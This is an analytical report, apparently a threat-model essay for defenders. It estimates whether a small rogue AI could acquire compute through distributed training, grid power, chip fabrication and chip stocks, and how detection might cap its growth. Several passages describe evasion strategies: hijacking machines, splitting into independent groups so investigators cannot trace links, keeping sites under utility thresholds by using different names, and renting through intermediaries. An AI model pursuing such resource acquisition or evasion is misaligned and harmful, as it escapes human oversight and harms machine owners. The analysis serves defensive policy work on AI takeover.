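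Covenant-72B performed respectably. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Its training used a little over half as much computing power as LLaMA-2-70B's, but the Meta model dates from 2023, and training data and methods have improved since. An earlier distributed model, Consilience 40B, scored 24.2% on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

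Covenant's chips were busy 94.5% of the time, with 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of training. Lidin and colleagues give the connections' speed limits as 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down, which many homes could get, but the figures fit much better if the limits were in megabytes, and so eight times as fast. At 110 megabits a second, a 2 GB update would take 143 seconds to upload, twice as long as the whole exchange reportedly lasted. Whichever unit is correct, a server with eight B200s belongs in a data centre, so this run is better evidence about scattered professional hardware than about home computers.

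0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's claim to be the largest. It announced that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over one-gigabit connections, and that it had begun training the model again in public so that others could check it. Parameter count alone doesn't measure the size of a training run, since a brief run on a large model can use less computing power than a long one on a small model.

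### Are distributed runs catching up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the most powerful active training network, the one behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That was about 1/300 of the 3 × 10²⁰ that a frontier data centre could manage. But distributed runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs only fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate a thousandfold gap in the size of runs closes in

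log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own answer was five and a half years, and it doubted that the growth would last that long.

The figures from 2026 look less favourable to distributed training. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1 had some 15 months earlier, or roughly a fivefold increase per year. If that is the new rate, distributed training is keeping pace with the frontier but not catching up. Two runs are very weak evidence of a trend, and a single large project could change the estimate.

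The 1/300 was probably too high as well. Based on the batch size, the average of 16.9 contributing servers and the length of each round, Covenant's useful speed was about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, roughly 1/4,000 of the frontier site's, and the whole run took about 80 days. It would have taken six days at Epoch AI's higher figure, which may describe what the chips could do in theory. The largest data centre has since grown to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would manage about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second by Epoch AI's method, three times the figure for December 2025.

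### How large a network could get

The world has plenty of chips. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with less than 2% of them at the largest site. To estimate how many of their owners would join a distributed training run, Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects.

Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred-day training run at that speed would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Bitcoin mining, which pays people to run machines, suggests a much higher ceiling. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion. Bitcoin chips can't train AI models, but the same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI hardware, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

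| Ceiling | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with the estimate for the largest models of 2026 | Compared with the projection for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Bitcoin, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 times | 2.3 times | 15% |

These ceilings leave out the loss from scattering. If a run over 10,000 sites needs six times as much computing power, the Bitcoin-sized network could only just match Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues also warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into training, because the two kinds of work make very different demands on a machine.

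So a volunteer network would stay far below the frontier, and a paid one could in principle have reached it in 2026 but would fall behind again by 2028. Real networks are far below both limits. By mid-2025, companies working on distributed training had raised a total of about $145 million, less than a sixth of the rent for one frontier run. Pluralis turned away most of its applicants, but it had only 612, counted by internet address.

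### What carries over to a rogue AI

The contributors to these runs wanted to take part. Covenant paid its contributors through a blockchain, and Pluralis's volunteers kept their machines online and their software up to date. A rogue AI could also pay people for the use of their machines, but that is a form of renting and takes the same money. If it hijacked machines instead, it would be working against their owners.

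It would also have to be selective about which machines it used. Pluralis accepted only machines with at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection, which rules out TV boxes with 4 GB. Even with machines that good, finishing a run the size of Grok 4's in 4.5 months would take about 500,000 of them at a time at the speed of the Pluralis run, before any penalty for the larger number of copies. The Smominru botnet was about that big in 2018, but very few of its Windows computers could have had suitable graphics cards.

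Defenders who remove machines slowly would shrink the fleet but not ruin the training run. Pluralis's contributors stayed for about three and a half days on average, and training continued after they left. A new machine spent about seven hours catching up before its work fully counted, so a machine that its owner recovers within a few hours contributes nothing. One that lasts three weeks, as METR's stolen key did, would lose less than 2% of its time to catching up. When many contributors left at once, the model got temporarily worse but recovered within a few thousand steps, or a few days.

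A rogue AI that installed its own software on every machine might be able to trust their results more than an open network can, and waste less of their work. Covenant had to check strangers' work for mistakes and cheating, and it used the updates of only 17 of the 24 or so servers active in a typical round.

All these runs also depended on a central component. Covenant's servers exchanged updates through one company's cloud storage. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model on its own machines, along with the service that admitted newcomers. Google's method uses a central program to merge the updates. Defenders who found such a component could stop the whole run by switching it off. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised yet, but that several developers wanted to build one, and that nobody might be able to shut down a run on such a system.

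Better methods of scattering a training run don't reduce the total computing it needs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that spreading a run out raises its cost moderately at first and steeply at larger scales. An actor that can't afford 100,000 chips in one place therefore can't afford the larger number it would need across many places. The methods help actors that have plenty of chips but can't connect them, and these are more likely to be large companies or states than small rogue AIs.

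The result about reinforcement learning is probably the more useful one for a small actor. Covenant-72B took about $900,000 worth of computing to reach the level of a model that anyone could download in 2023, so the case against training from scratch applies to scattered machines too. That case doesn't apply to improving an open model. In the earlier example of a month's reinforcement learning on 20 H100s, generating the attempts took 8,900 of the 14,200 chip-hours. Scattered servers could do that part almost as well as a cluster, provided that each could hold the model. Only the remaining 5,300 chip-hours would need chips with fast connections, and seven or eight H100s, or about one ordinary server, could supply those in a month.

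## Electricity supply and chip fabrication

An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts (kW) at full load, slightly less than a fast home charger for an electric car. A cluster of 100,000 such chips draws as much as a small city, and the factory that makes the chips costs tens of billions of dollars. Large grid connections and leading-edge chip factories are the biggest indivisible inputs in AI, but almost everyone uses power stations and chip factories without owning one. These inputs limit a small rogue AI's growth only if it has to pay for the whole unit itself.

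### How much power the chips need

The server draws about 1.3 kW per chip, including its processors, memory and fans. Cooling and electrical losses add roughly a tenth in an efficient data centre, bringing the total to 1.4 kW. The table assumes a price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is fairly typical for American industry. It gives larger draws in megawatts (1 MW is 1,000 kW).

| H100s | Power draw | Average American homes using as much | Connection needed | Electricity per month |
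|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 kW | 9 | The ordinary supply of a house or small office | $740 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,200 | Its own transformer on a local distribution line | $92,000 |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 117,000 | Its own substation on the high-voltage transmission network | $9.2 million |

An American house with a 200-amp supply can draw up to 48 kW, so one server is well within its limit. The owner would have to remove the server's heat, and the meter would show more than eight times the usual consumption. Utilities and police have long used such readings to find indoor cannabis farms.

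A thousand chips use about as much power as a small factory. An ordinary business can request a connection of that size, though the utility may take some months to install the transformer. A site that draws 140 MW needs a substation because a local line can't carry that much power, and large substation transformers can take two years or more to arrive.

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips. A thousand H100s rent for about $2 million a month and use $92,000 worth of electricity, less than 5% of the rent. A customer who rents chips pays for power through the hourly price and never deals with a utility. When machines are hijacked, their owners pay for the electricity. Electricity supply can therefore be a barrier only to an actor that houses its own chips, and mostly to one that houses a great many.

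### What utilities demand from large customers

To serve a very large customer, a utility has to build lines and substations that last for decades. If the customer left after two years, the utility's other customers would have to pay for them. Many American utilities now have large-load tariffs, which commit big customers to pay for a long time whether or not they use the power.

AEP Ohio, which supplies much of central Ohio, applies its tariff to new data centre loads above 25 MW, according to Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio’s Data Center*. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, will introduce a similar customer class on 1 January 2027, according to WYDaily (2025). In Texas, Senate Bill 6 of 2025 set the threshold at 75 MW unless regulators choose a lower one. At 1.4 kW per chip, 25 MW supplies about 18,000 H100s and 75 MW about 54,000.

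| | AEP Ohio | Dominion | Texas under SB 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry size | More than 25 MW | 25 MW or more | More than 75 MW |
| Contract length | Up to 4 years of build-up, then at least 8 years | 14 years, including up to 4 of build-up | Depends on the contract |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | 85% of contracted demand for wires, 60% for generation | Based on contracted peak demand, in a draft standard contract |
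| Collateral | 50% of the minimum charges over the whole contract | Up to 60% of the minimum charges over the whole contract | Security per megawatt, a contribution to construction, or similar |

The contract length for Dominion comes from the regulator's order, as quoted by the Thomas Jefferson Institute, a Virginia think tank. The collateral requirement comes from a Citizen Portal summary of a legislative hearing. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* lists the forms of security that Texas accepts. The size threshold varies by state, and Pennsylvania's model tariff starts at 50 MW, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026).

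AEP Ohio's customers can end their contracts early by paying three years of minimum charges, but only starting five years after the build-up ends. On the shortest permitted contract, three years remain at that point, so leaving early saves nothing. A customer that signs up for 140 MW has therefore in effect committed to paying the minimum charges for the whole term.

If the minimum charges are $10 a month per kW, a round figure for illustration, a customer charged for at least 85 per cent of 140 MW, or 119,000 kW, owes at least $1.19 million a month. Over 12 years that comes to $171 million, ignoring the lower charges during the build-up. The collateral is half of that, $86 million. AEP Ohio's *data center tariff* waives it for a customer that has credit ratings of at least A- and A3 and more than ten times the collateral in cash, here over $860 million.

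A small rogue AI has no credit rating, and the $86 million collateral is more than the largest known ransom payment. But 100,000 H100s in servers at $300,000 each cost $3.75 billion, so anyone who could buy the chips could also post the collateral. Even the 18,000 chips that would bring a customer to the 25 MW threshold cost about $670 million. The financial terms therefore apply only to actors that are already rich. The main obstacle for a rogue AI would be the length of the terms, since it would have to commit for 12 years to a named site that the police can visit. AEP Ohio also requires every applicant to identify a site and to own it or hold exclusive rights to it.

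Lawful AI companies have also had trouble with these commitments. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* suggests that utilities' fear of default is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger technology companies to build their data centres.

An actor could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its chips among sites. Six sites of 23 MW would hold nearly 100,000 H100s. But AEP Ohio counts a customer's total load, and Pennsylvania's model tariff covers groups of neighbouring customers that reach 100 MW together. SB 6 requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas if approval of one would change or end another. To stay below the threshold, the actor would have to put the sites in different utilities' territories or under different names, which means more landlords, more contracts and more people who might ask questions.

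AEP Ohio has a companion tariff for "mobile" data centres, a category that includes cryptocurrency mines. According to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*, it starts at only 1 MW, enough for about 700 H100s. The tariff could therefore apply to an actor that keeps its chips in containers because it expects to move.

### How long a connection takes

Customers in the United States that ask for 200 MW or more wait over 55 months, according to Epoch AI. Frontier training runs have been growing fivefold a year, and at that pace they would be about 1,600 times larger after 55 months. The pace may well not last, partly because everyone else is waiting for power too. An actor that joined the queue today to power a frontier cluster would find it far below the frontier by the time the power arrived.

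Money shortens the wait only a little. T&D World's *Google, Ohio Power Propose $10.8M Voluntary Transmission Upgrade Initiative to Add Capacity* reports that in November 2026 Google offered to pay $10.8 million towards better power lines in Ohio. In return, it would get 24 MW of already contracted capacity about two years sooner. That is $450,000 per megawatt, or roughly $630 for each H100 the connection could supply. The upgrade would still take until late 2028.

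Grid connection queues include projects that nobody will build. AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centres in March 2023, when it expected 30,000 MW of extra demand from them. After the new tariff took effect in 2025, applicants paid for studies of 36 sites totalling about 13,000 MW, according to AEP Ohio's *DCT Load Study Letter* (2025). Some developers may have left for other reasons, but the tariff's long commitments seem to have driven out many speculative requests.

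In Texas, by contrast, the state's utility commission dropped a non-refundable fee in September 2026 that it had proposed in March (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026) gives the abandoned fee as $50,000 per megawatt, which would have been $7 million for a 140 MW site. Applicants now pay $100,000 for the first study, whatever the size of the project. A customer can also fall two years behind its schedule before the utility has to report the capacity as unused.

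A fairly successful criminal could afford $100,000, but that would buy only a place in a very long queue for grid power. By August 2026, requests in Texas had reached 474,000 MW, about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on 3 August, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, stopped approving new power supply to data centres of 75 MW or more. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed approvals. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December.

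Even before the audit, ERCOT had not planned to finish the transmission plan for its first group of projects until autumn 2027, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. The pause may also outlast the audit, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

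### Faster connections for customers who can switch off

Federal rules are also changing. In October 2025 the Energy Department proposed that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) set rules for connecting loads above 20 MW, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). FERC chose a regional approach, and on 18 June 2026 it ordered six grid operators to either defend their existing rules or propose new ones. All six have filed proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares.

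PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to the East Coast, wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a 12-month cycle. It would connect customers sooner if they could cut their use within five minutes of being told to. The first failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and the second would end the service. SPP, the operator in the central states, proposes a service for flexible customers under which it would cut their power to zero whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour.

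AI training can tolerate terms like these better than most industries can, because a developer can save a training run and resume it later. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76,000 MW of data centres if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. But a rogue AI on such a contract would give the grid operator the right to turn it off at five minutes' notice. Texas goes further and requires new large loads to have equipment that lets utilities disconnect them in an emergency.

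Grid operators will also know where the large loads are. On 12 October 2026, PJM opened a registry in which utilities record large users at a single site, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut these customers off first in a shortage because that decision belongs to the states. The registry gives defenders an initial list of sites to investigate, though it won't show who is running which model.

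### Generating power on site

An owner can avoid the queue by generating its own electricity. One server needs about 11 kW, which a large household generator can supply. A single diesel generator can power 1,000 chips, burning about 266,000 litres of fuel a month. At $1 a litre, the fuel costs nearly three times as much as grid electricity, but only 13% of what the chips would cost to rent. It would take eight or nine tanker deliveries a month, which neighbours may notice. Solar panels need no deliveries, but supplying 1.4 MW day and night would require about 30 to 40 acres of panels and a lot of batteries.

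For 1,000 chips, then, power can't be an absolute barrier. At worst it adds a modest cost and some visibility.

Large companies generate some of their own power. Epoch AI notes that xAI's Colossus and Meta's Orion both started with hundreds of megawatts of off-grid supply. Developers usually treat this as a stopgap until they can connect to the grid. A site that needed gigawatts would require something like its own large gas pipeline, and makers of big gas turbines have years of orders to fill.

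On-site generation doesn't always free the owner from the tariffs. AEP Ohio lets a customer subtract its generators' capacity from its contracted capacity if equipment prevents the customer from drawing more than the contracted amount. Pennsylvania counts a customer's full load when deciding whether the customer is large, regardless of how much of the power the customer generates. PJM proposes to let a retail customer use on-site generation to offset at most 50 MW of its grid use, with some exemptions.

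### Ten gigawatts in 23 pieces

Epoch AI examined how a developer might supply 10 gigawatts (10,000 MW) to a training run, more than any single American site could easily provide. It identified 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each. A developer could build a data centre next to each plant and link them with 4,800 km of optical fibre. The cluster would have about 3.7 million GPUs and could complete a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days.

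The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with some $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips. Waiting for data to cross the network would add at most five days. The plants on the map might not have that capacity to sell, so the map is only an illustration. Epoch AI concludes that power shortages are unlikely to slow the growth of AI much, although it expects companies to prefer single sites for as long as they can get them.

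The study shows that a developer can divide its demand for power among several sites, but even the smallest site, at 300 MW, would power more than 200,000 H100s. The network links between sites also set a minimum size for each one. Each site needs a link of 6 million gigabits per second to each of two neighbours, and one 72-chip rack has ports for 28,800 gigabits per second. Filling both links takes about 417 racks, which draw around 82 MW and have no ports left for traffic inside the site. Training methods that exchange data less often would lower that minimum but somewhat reduce quality.

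A rogue AI that wanted 1,000 chips could put them anywhere, so it gains nothing from this design.

### Why chip factories are so large

A chip factory prints circuits on silicon discs 30 cm across, called wafers, and cuts each one into chips. By a common industry estimate, a factory for the 2-nanometre generation, the newest in volume production, costs about $28 billion if it is built to process 50,000 wafers a month. Each wafer yields roughly 50 working chips the size of an H100's main processor, so the factory could make 2.5 million of them a month. At that rate, it could make enough for a 100,000-chip cluster in a little over a day.

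A chip factory is hard to scale down. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps on dozens of kinds of machine, and a factory needs at least one of each kind, however few wafers it processes. The machines also work at different speeds, so a small factory must leave most of them idle much of the time, while a large one can buy each kind in the proportion that keeps them busy.

The best-known example of an indivisible input is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It sells about 40 to 50 a year at around $200 million each, and the newest version costs nearly twice as much. The buyers for volume production are TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron, and Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese newcomer, is preparing to join them.

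One EUV machine can expose perhaps 160 wafers an hour. If it runs 70% of the time, it makes about 82,000 exposures a month, enough for about 4,100 wafers if each needs 20 exposures. The smallest line with a fully used EUV machine could make about 200,000 H100-sized chips a month, twice what a frontier-sized cluster needs in total. No useful smaller version exists, and ASML's engineers have to install and maintain the machines, so an actor that stole one could not run it for long.

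Rapidus gives some idea of what it costs to enter chip fabrication. The company licensed its basic process from IBM and has Japanese government backing, but still estimated that it would need about 5 trillion yen (over $30 billion) to reach mass production.

A factory can make chips without EUV by using older machines, as Chinese companies do because the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell them EUV machines. The older machines need several exposures where an EUV machine needs one, which raises costs and lowers the share of chips that work. A much older process is far cheaper, but its chips do less computation per unit of electricity. A chipmaker can therefore operate behind the leading edge if it accepts worse chips, but it needs at least one complete production line to make any chips.

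### Sharing a wafer

Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company such as TSMC that makes chips for others. The designer must pay for a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip. A leading-edge set costs roughly $10 million to $40 million. At $20 million, the masks add $200 per chip to an order of 100,000 and $200,000 per chip to an order of 100.

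Small customers can share this cost by using a multi-project wafer, for which the foundry puts several customers' designs on one set of masks. The largest area a machine can print at once is 858 square millimetres, enough for 20 designs of about 40 square millimetres each. Each customer then pays a twentieth of the mask cost, or $1 million in this example. Universities and start-ups have used services like this for decades.

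Sharing a wafer among 20 designs raises the cost of silicon per chip, because the wafer holds only about 65 copies of each design, compared with about 1,300 on a wafer used for a single customer's design. At $17,000 a wafer, and ignoring defects, the silicon for each chip costs $262 on a shared wafer and $13 on an exclusive one.

Suppose a customer wanted as much silicon as there is in 100,000 H100s. It would need about 2 million of the small chips.

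| | Shared masks | Own masks |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | $1 million | $20 million |
| Wafers | 31,300 | 1,565 |
| Cost of wafers | $532 million | $27 million |
| Total | $533 million | $47 million |

Sharing a wafer saves money on the first few hundred chips but is very wasteful for millions. A foundry would also be reluctant to use scarce capacity on wafers that mostly hold designs nobody has ordered, and it normally delivers only tens or hundreds of chips from a shared run. An H100's main processor, at 814 square millimetres, fills almost the whole printing area and leaves no room for a second design. A small actor can therefore use multi-project wafers to check that its design works, but not to supply a cluster.

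Besides finished wafers, making AI chips requires stacks of fast memory and a packaging line that joins the memory to the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory in large volumes, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. Large customers reserve wafers, memory and packaging far in advance. In late 2025, Nvidia had committed about $50 billion to its suppliers, and SK Hynix said that customers had already reserved all of its 2026 memory output. A newcomer that got wafers but no memory could not make AI chips.

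### When the factory becomes a barrier

None of this affects an actor that can buy finished chips. A $28 billion factory that makes 50,000 wafers a month for five years produces 3 million wafers, so each wafer carries about $9,300 of the construction cost. At 50 chips per wafer, that is less than $190 per chip. An eight-chip server priced at $300,000 works out at $37,500 per chip, so about half of one per cent of the price pays for the factory. An actor that buys eight chips gets the same chips as Microsoft and pays about $1,500 towards the factory.

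An actor that could get chips only from its own factory would have to pay the full $28 billion to build it. If the factory made 100,000 chips and then stopped, this would add $280,000 to the cost of each chip. A factory's size is therefore a barrier only if suppliers refuse to deal with the actor. Grid connections likewise matter little as long as the actor can rent chips that already have power.

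It is hard to cut off the supply of chips completely, as smuggling into China shows. Defenders would have to block sales of new and used chips, block rentals, and prevent theft. A rogue AI has fewer resources than China but needs far fewer chips, and someone selling eight used chips may never ask who the buyer is.

Because so few companies make chips, governments can require a feature in every new chip, such as a way to confirm its location, and the feature will remain when the chip is resold. The requirement would not affect chips already sold.

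### How long a stock of chips would last

If defenders cut off all new supply, the actor would still have the chips it already had, and these wear out slowly. In Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 16,000 chips, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions in 54 days and faulty GPU memory caused another 72. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year. Many such faults disappear after a restart, so the true loss rate for new chips is probably lower, though old chips fail more often.

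If a share d of the chips fails each year, an actor that starts with N chips has

N × (1 − d)^t

left after t years. The table starts with 1,000.

| Losses | Chips after 5 years | Chips after 10 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 859 | 737 | 23 years |
| 9% a year | 624 | 389 | 7 years |
| 20% a year | 328 | 107 | 3 years |
| 9% a year, and defenders seize 5% a month | 29 | 1 | 1 year |

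Even if 20% of its chips failed each year, the actor could still run about 20 compressed copies of GLM-5.2 after a decade, so cutting off its supply of new chips would take a very long time to shut it down. Finding and seizing 5% of its chips each month would work much faster.

The actor's stock of chips would lose value relative to newer hardware well before it failed. If computing power per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, a lawful buyer in five years will get more than seven times as much for the same money. Cutting off the actor's supply of new chips would therefore stop it from growing and leave it further behind each year. That is a large part of what defenders want, but the actor would keep whatever abilities it already had.

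The outcome would be different if the factories stopped for everyone, for example because of a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. At a loss rate of 9% a year, the world's stock of 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would shrink to a little under 10 million in five years. Frontier developers could no longer pull ahead by adding hardware, and a rogue AI's stock of 1,000 chips would shrink no faster than theirs. The rogue AI could also try to rent, buy or hijack some of the millions of ageing chips, but it would compete for them with everyone else who had lost their supplier.

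## A worked case: does a small rogue AI stall or catch up?

Suppose a rogue AI has the equivalent of 1,000 H100s and a copy of a good open-weight model. No indivisible input is large enough to stop it from operating at this size. It can run about 200 compressed copies of GLM-5.2, its rent is about $2 million a month, and the data centers it rents from supply the 1.4 MW of power. A month of reinforcement learning on 20 H100s would use 2% of its chips, but training a frontier model would take about a hundred times the computing capacity it has.

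Whether it can close that gap depends on how fast it grows relative to the frontier. By Epoch AI's count, the largest known AI site had 300,000 H100-equivalents in the summer of 2025 and 470,000 that December. In late November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1,475,000. An actor that held 1,000 chips throughout would have gone from 1/300 of the leading site's size to 1/1,475 in about 17 months.

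### How long catching up would take

Let G be the gap, meaning the frontier site's chips divided by the actor's. If the actor's stock grows by a factor of a each year and the frontier's by a factor of f, the gap closes after

t = ln(G) ÷ (ln a − ln f) years

If a is no larger than f, the gap never closes.

The computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The largest sites have grown more slowly, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The table uses both rates.

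| Actor's yearly growth | Gap of 300, frontier growing 5-fold | Gap of 1,475, frontier growing 5-fold | Gap of 1,475, frontier growing 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4.1 years | 5.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 10-fold | 8.2 years | 10.5 years | 6.5 years |
| 5-fold | Never | Never | 17 years |
| 3-fold | Never | Never | Never |

How long a rogue AI takes to catch up depends more on growth rates than on the size of the gap. If the AI grows 20-fold a year, making the gap five times larger adds a little over a year, while cutting its growth to 10-fold doubles the time. Nobody has measured a rogue AI's growth rate. The 20-fold figure is the rate at which distributed training runs grew after 2020, from a tiny base. The rest of this case assumes that the frontier grows fivefold a year, which makes it the harder target.

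### Why such growth is unlikely to last

Growing 20-fold from 1,000 chips is plausible for a while. After that the numbers get silly.

| Years from now | Chips at 20-fold growth | Yearly rent at $2,000 a month per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $24 million |
| 1 | 20,000 | $480 million |
| 2 | 400,000 | $9.6 billion |
| 3 | 8 million | $192 billion |
| 4 | 160 million | $3.8 trillion |

After one year the actor would be paying more than half of what all the world's ransomware gangs collect, and after two years more than ten times what they collect. The actor's fourth-year compute would be about ten times the world's whole stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. Renting it would cost several times the world's yearly capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts at nearly $1 trillion. When the actor caught up, after 5.3 years, it and the frontier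 site would each have about 7 billion H100-equivalents. The frontier can't keep growing fivefold for that long either, so the 5.3 years compares two growth rates and is not a forecast.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, supposes that a GPU costs $1 an hour and asks whether an AI could earn that much without interruption. If so, Segerie argues, its numbers could grow roughly exponentially, though they would probably level off. But an AI that earns only its rent stays the same size, so it needs a surplus to grow. To grow 20-fold a year, it has to add 28% to its stock every month, so a chip that rents for $2,000 a month has to earn about $2,570. To keep pace with a frontier that grows fivefold a year, the same chip has to earn about $2,290.

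There is reason to distrust even these modest margins. If an ordinary H100 reliably earned 28% more than its rent every month, lawful companies would rent every H100 they could find, and rents would rise until the surplus was gone. A rogue AI could keep a surplus only by doing something that lawful companies can't or won't do. Crime is the most obvious option, but the number of victims who can pay is limited, and later victims will be warier because they will have heard about the earlier ones.

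### Losses at a constant rate

So far the actor has kept every chip it acquired. To include losses, it helps to use monthly rates, compounded continuously. Growth of 20-fold a year is then about 25% a month and growth of 5-fold is about 13.4%. The time to catch up is

t = ln(G) ÷ (g − δ − φ) months

where g is the actor's growth rate before losses, δ is the rate at which it loses chips to seizure and shutdown, and φ is the frontier's growth rate.

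| Chips lost per month | Average time the actor keeps a chip | What happens to an actor with g = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Catches up in 5.3 years |
| 5% | 20 months | Catches up in 9.3 years |
| 10% | 10 months | Catches up in 39 years |
| 12% | 8 months | Grows, but falls further behind |
| More than 25% | Less than 4 months | Shrinks |

Defenders can keep this actor behind the frontier by finding its chips within eight months on average, but to make it shrink they have to find them within four. An actor whose hijacked machines lasted only three weeks, as METR's stolen key did, would have to acquire new ones almost six times as fast as the actor in the table just to stay the same size.

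### A ceiling with no large unit behind it

A constant loss rate probably understates a large actor's losses. More chips mean more suppliers, larger bills and more victims, and an investigator who finds one account may be able to trace it to the next. Police also put more effort into catching bigger criminals.

Suppose the loss rate is 5% a month plus one percentage point for every 1,000 chips. In symbols, δ = δ₀ + bK, where K is the number of chips in thousands, δ₀ is 5% and b is 1%. Growth stops when losses equal gains, which happens at

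K = (g − δ₀) ÷ b = (25% − 5%) ÷ 1% = 20

The actor levels off at 20,000 chips.

| Years from now | No losses | Losses of 5% a month | Losses that rise with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 7,300 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 120,000 | 17,200 |
| 3 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 19,700 |

No input in this example is indivisible. The actor can add chips one at a time, and each chip earns as much as the last, but detection still stops its growth. An analyst who saw several rogue AIs stall at around 20,000 chips might look for a large unit they couldn't afford. The analyst might settle on AEP Ohio's special terms for data centres, which begin at about 18,000 H100s, but the match would be a coincidence. An observed ceiling is therefore weak evidence of an indivisible input, and a defender who accepted it as proof might cut spending on detection and let the actor grow.

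The opposite mistake is also possible. If a large unit is the barrier, defenders may credit their own detective work for the AI's failure to grow and neglect to guard the unit.

### Telling the two kinds of ceiling apart

Turnover is probably the best clue. At the detection ceiling, the actor still acquires 25% of its stock every month, or 5,000 chips, and loses 5,000. An actor that has stalled for want of a large unit would show much less turnover, and money might pile up while it saved. (An actor that stays small on purpose to avoid attention would look much the same, so low turnover with unspent money doesn't settle the matter.)

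The effect of a windfall also helps show whether a detection ceiling or a growth trap is holding the actor back. If a theft takes the actor from 20,000 chips to 40,000, the loss rate in the example rises to 45% a month and the actor shrinks back. In a growth trap, as in the model with two stable sizes, a windfall that carried it past the threshold would let it keep growing. Changes in policing give similar evidence. Halving b doubles the detection ceiling to 40,000 chips. If the actor instead needed a large indivisible unit to grow, weaker policing might change very little until the actor could acquire that unit, and then a great deal.

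Defenders can study lawful start-ups without waiting for a population of rogue AIs to appear. Start-ups need the same clusters and power connections but don't have to hide. If they routinely grow from 20,000 chips to 50,000, no technical minimum lies between those sizes. But start-ups can also borrow and sign contracts, so the comparison can't separate the effects of detection from those of having no legal identity.

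Whether the actor splits up would also help show which obstacle it faces. If losses rise with the size of each group of machines, the actor does better as many small groups that know little about one another. Ten independent groups could each reach 20,000 chips. If the obstacle is a large minimum unit, the actor does better to pool its resources. An actor that wants both to survive and to train a strong model faces a tradeoff, because investigators can follow the links that let its groups train together from one group to the next.

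### Open markets, tight markets and a pause

The case above assumes open chip markets, where the actor pays the ordinary price. If sellers check their customers more carefully, it may have to pay an intermediary a surcharge to rent chips on its behalf. Because its surplus is thin, even a small surcharge slows its growth a lot. If it earns $2,570 per chip, a 10% surcharge on the rent cuts its growth before losses from 25% a month to about 15%, and a 20% surcharge cuts it to about 7%.

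If a pause at the frontier keeps the largest site at 1,475,000 chips, φ is zero and the actor only has to reach a fixed target.

| Variant | Catch-up time with no losses | Catch-up time with losses of 5% a month | Ceiling if losses rise with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open markets | 5.3 years | 9.3 years | 20,000 chips |
| 10% surcharge | 30 years | Never | 10,400 chips |
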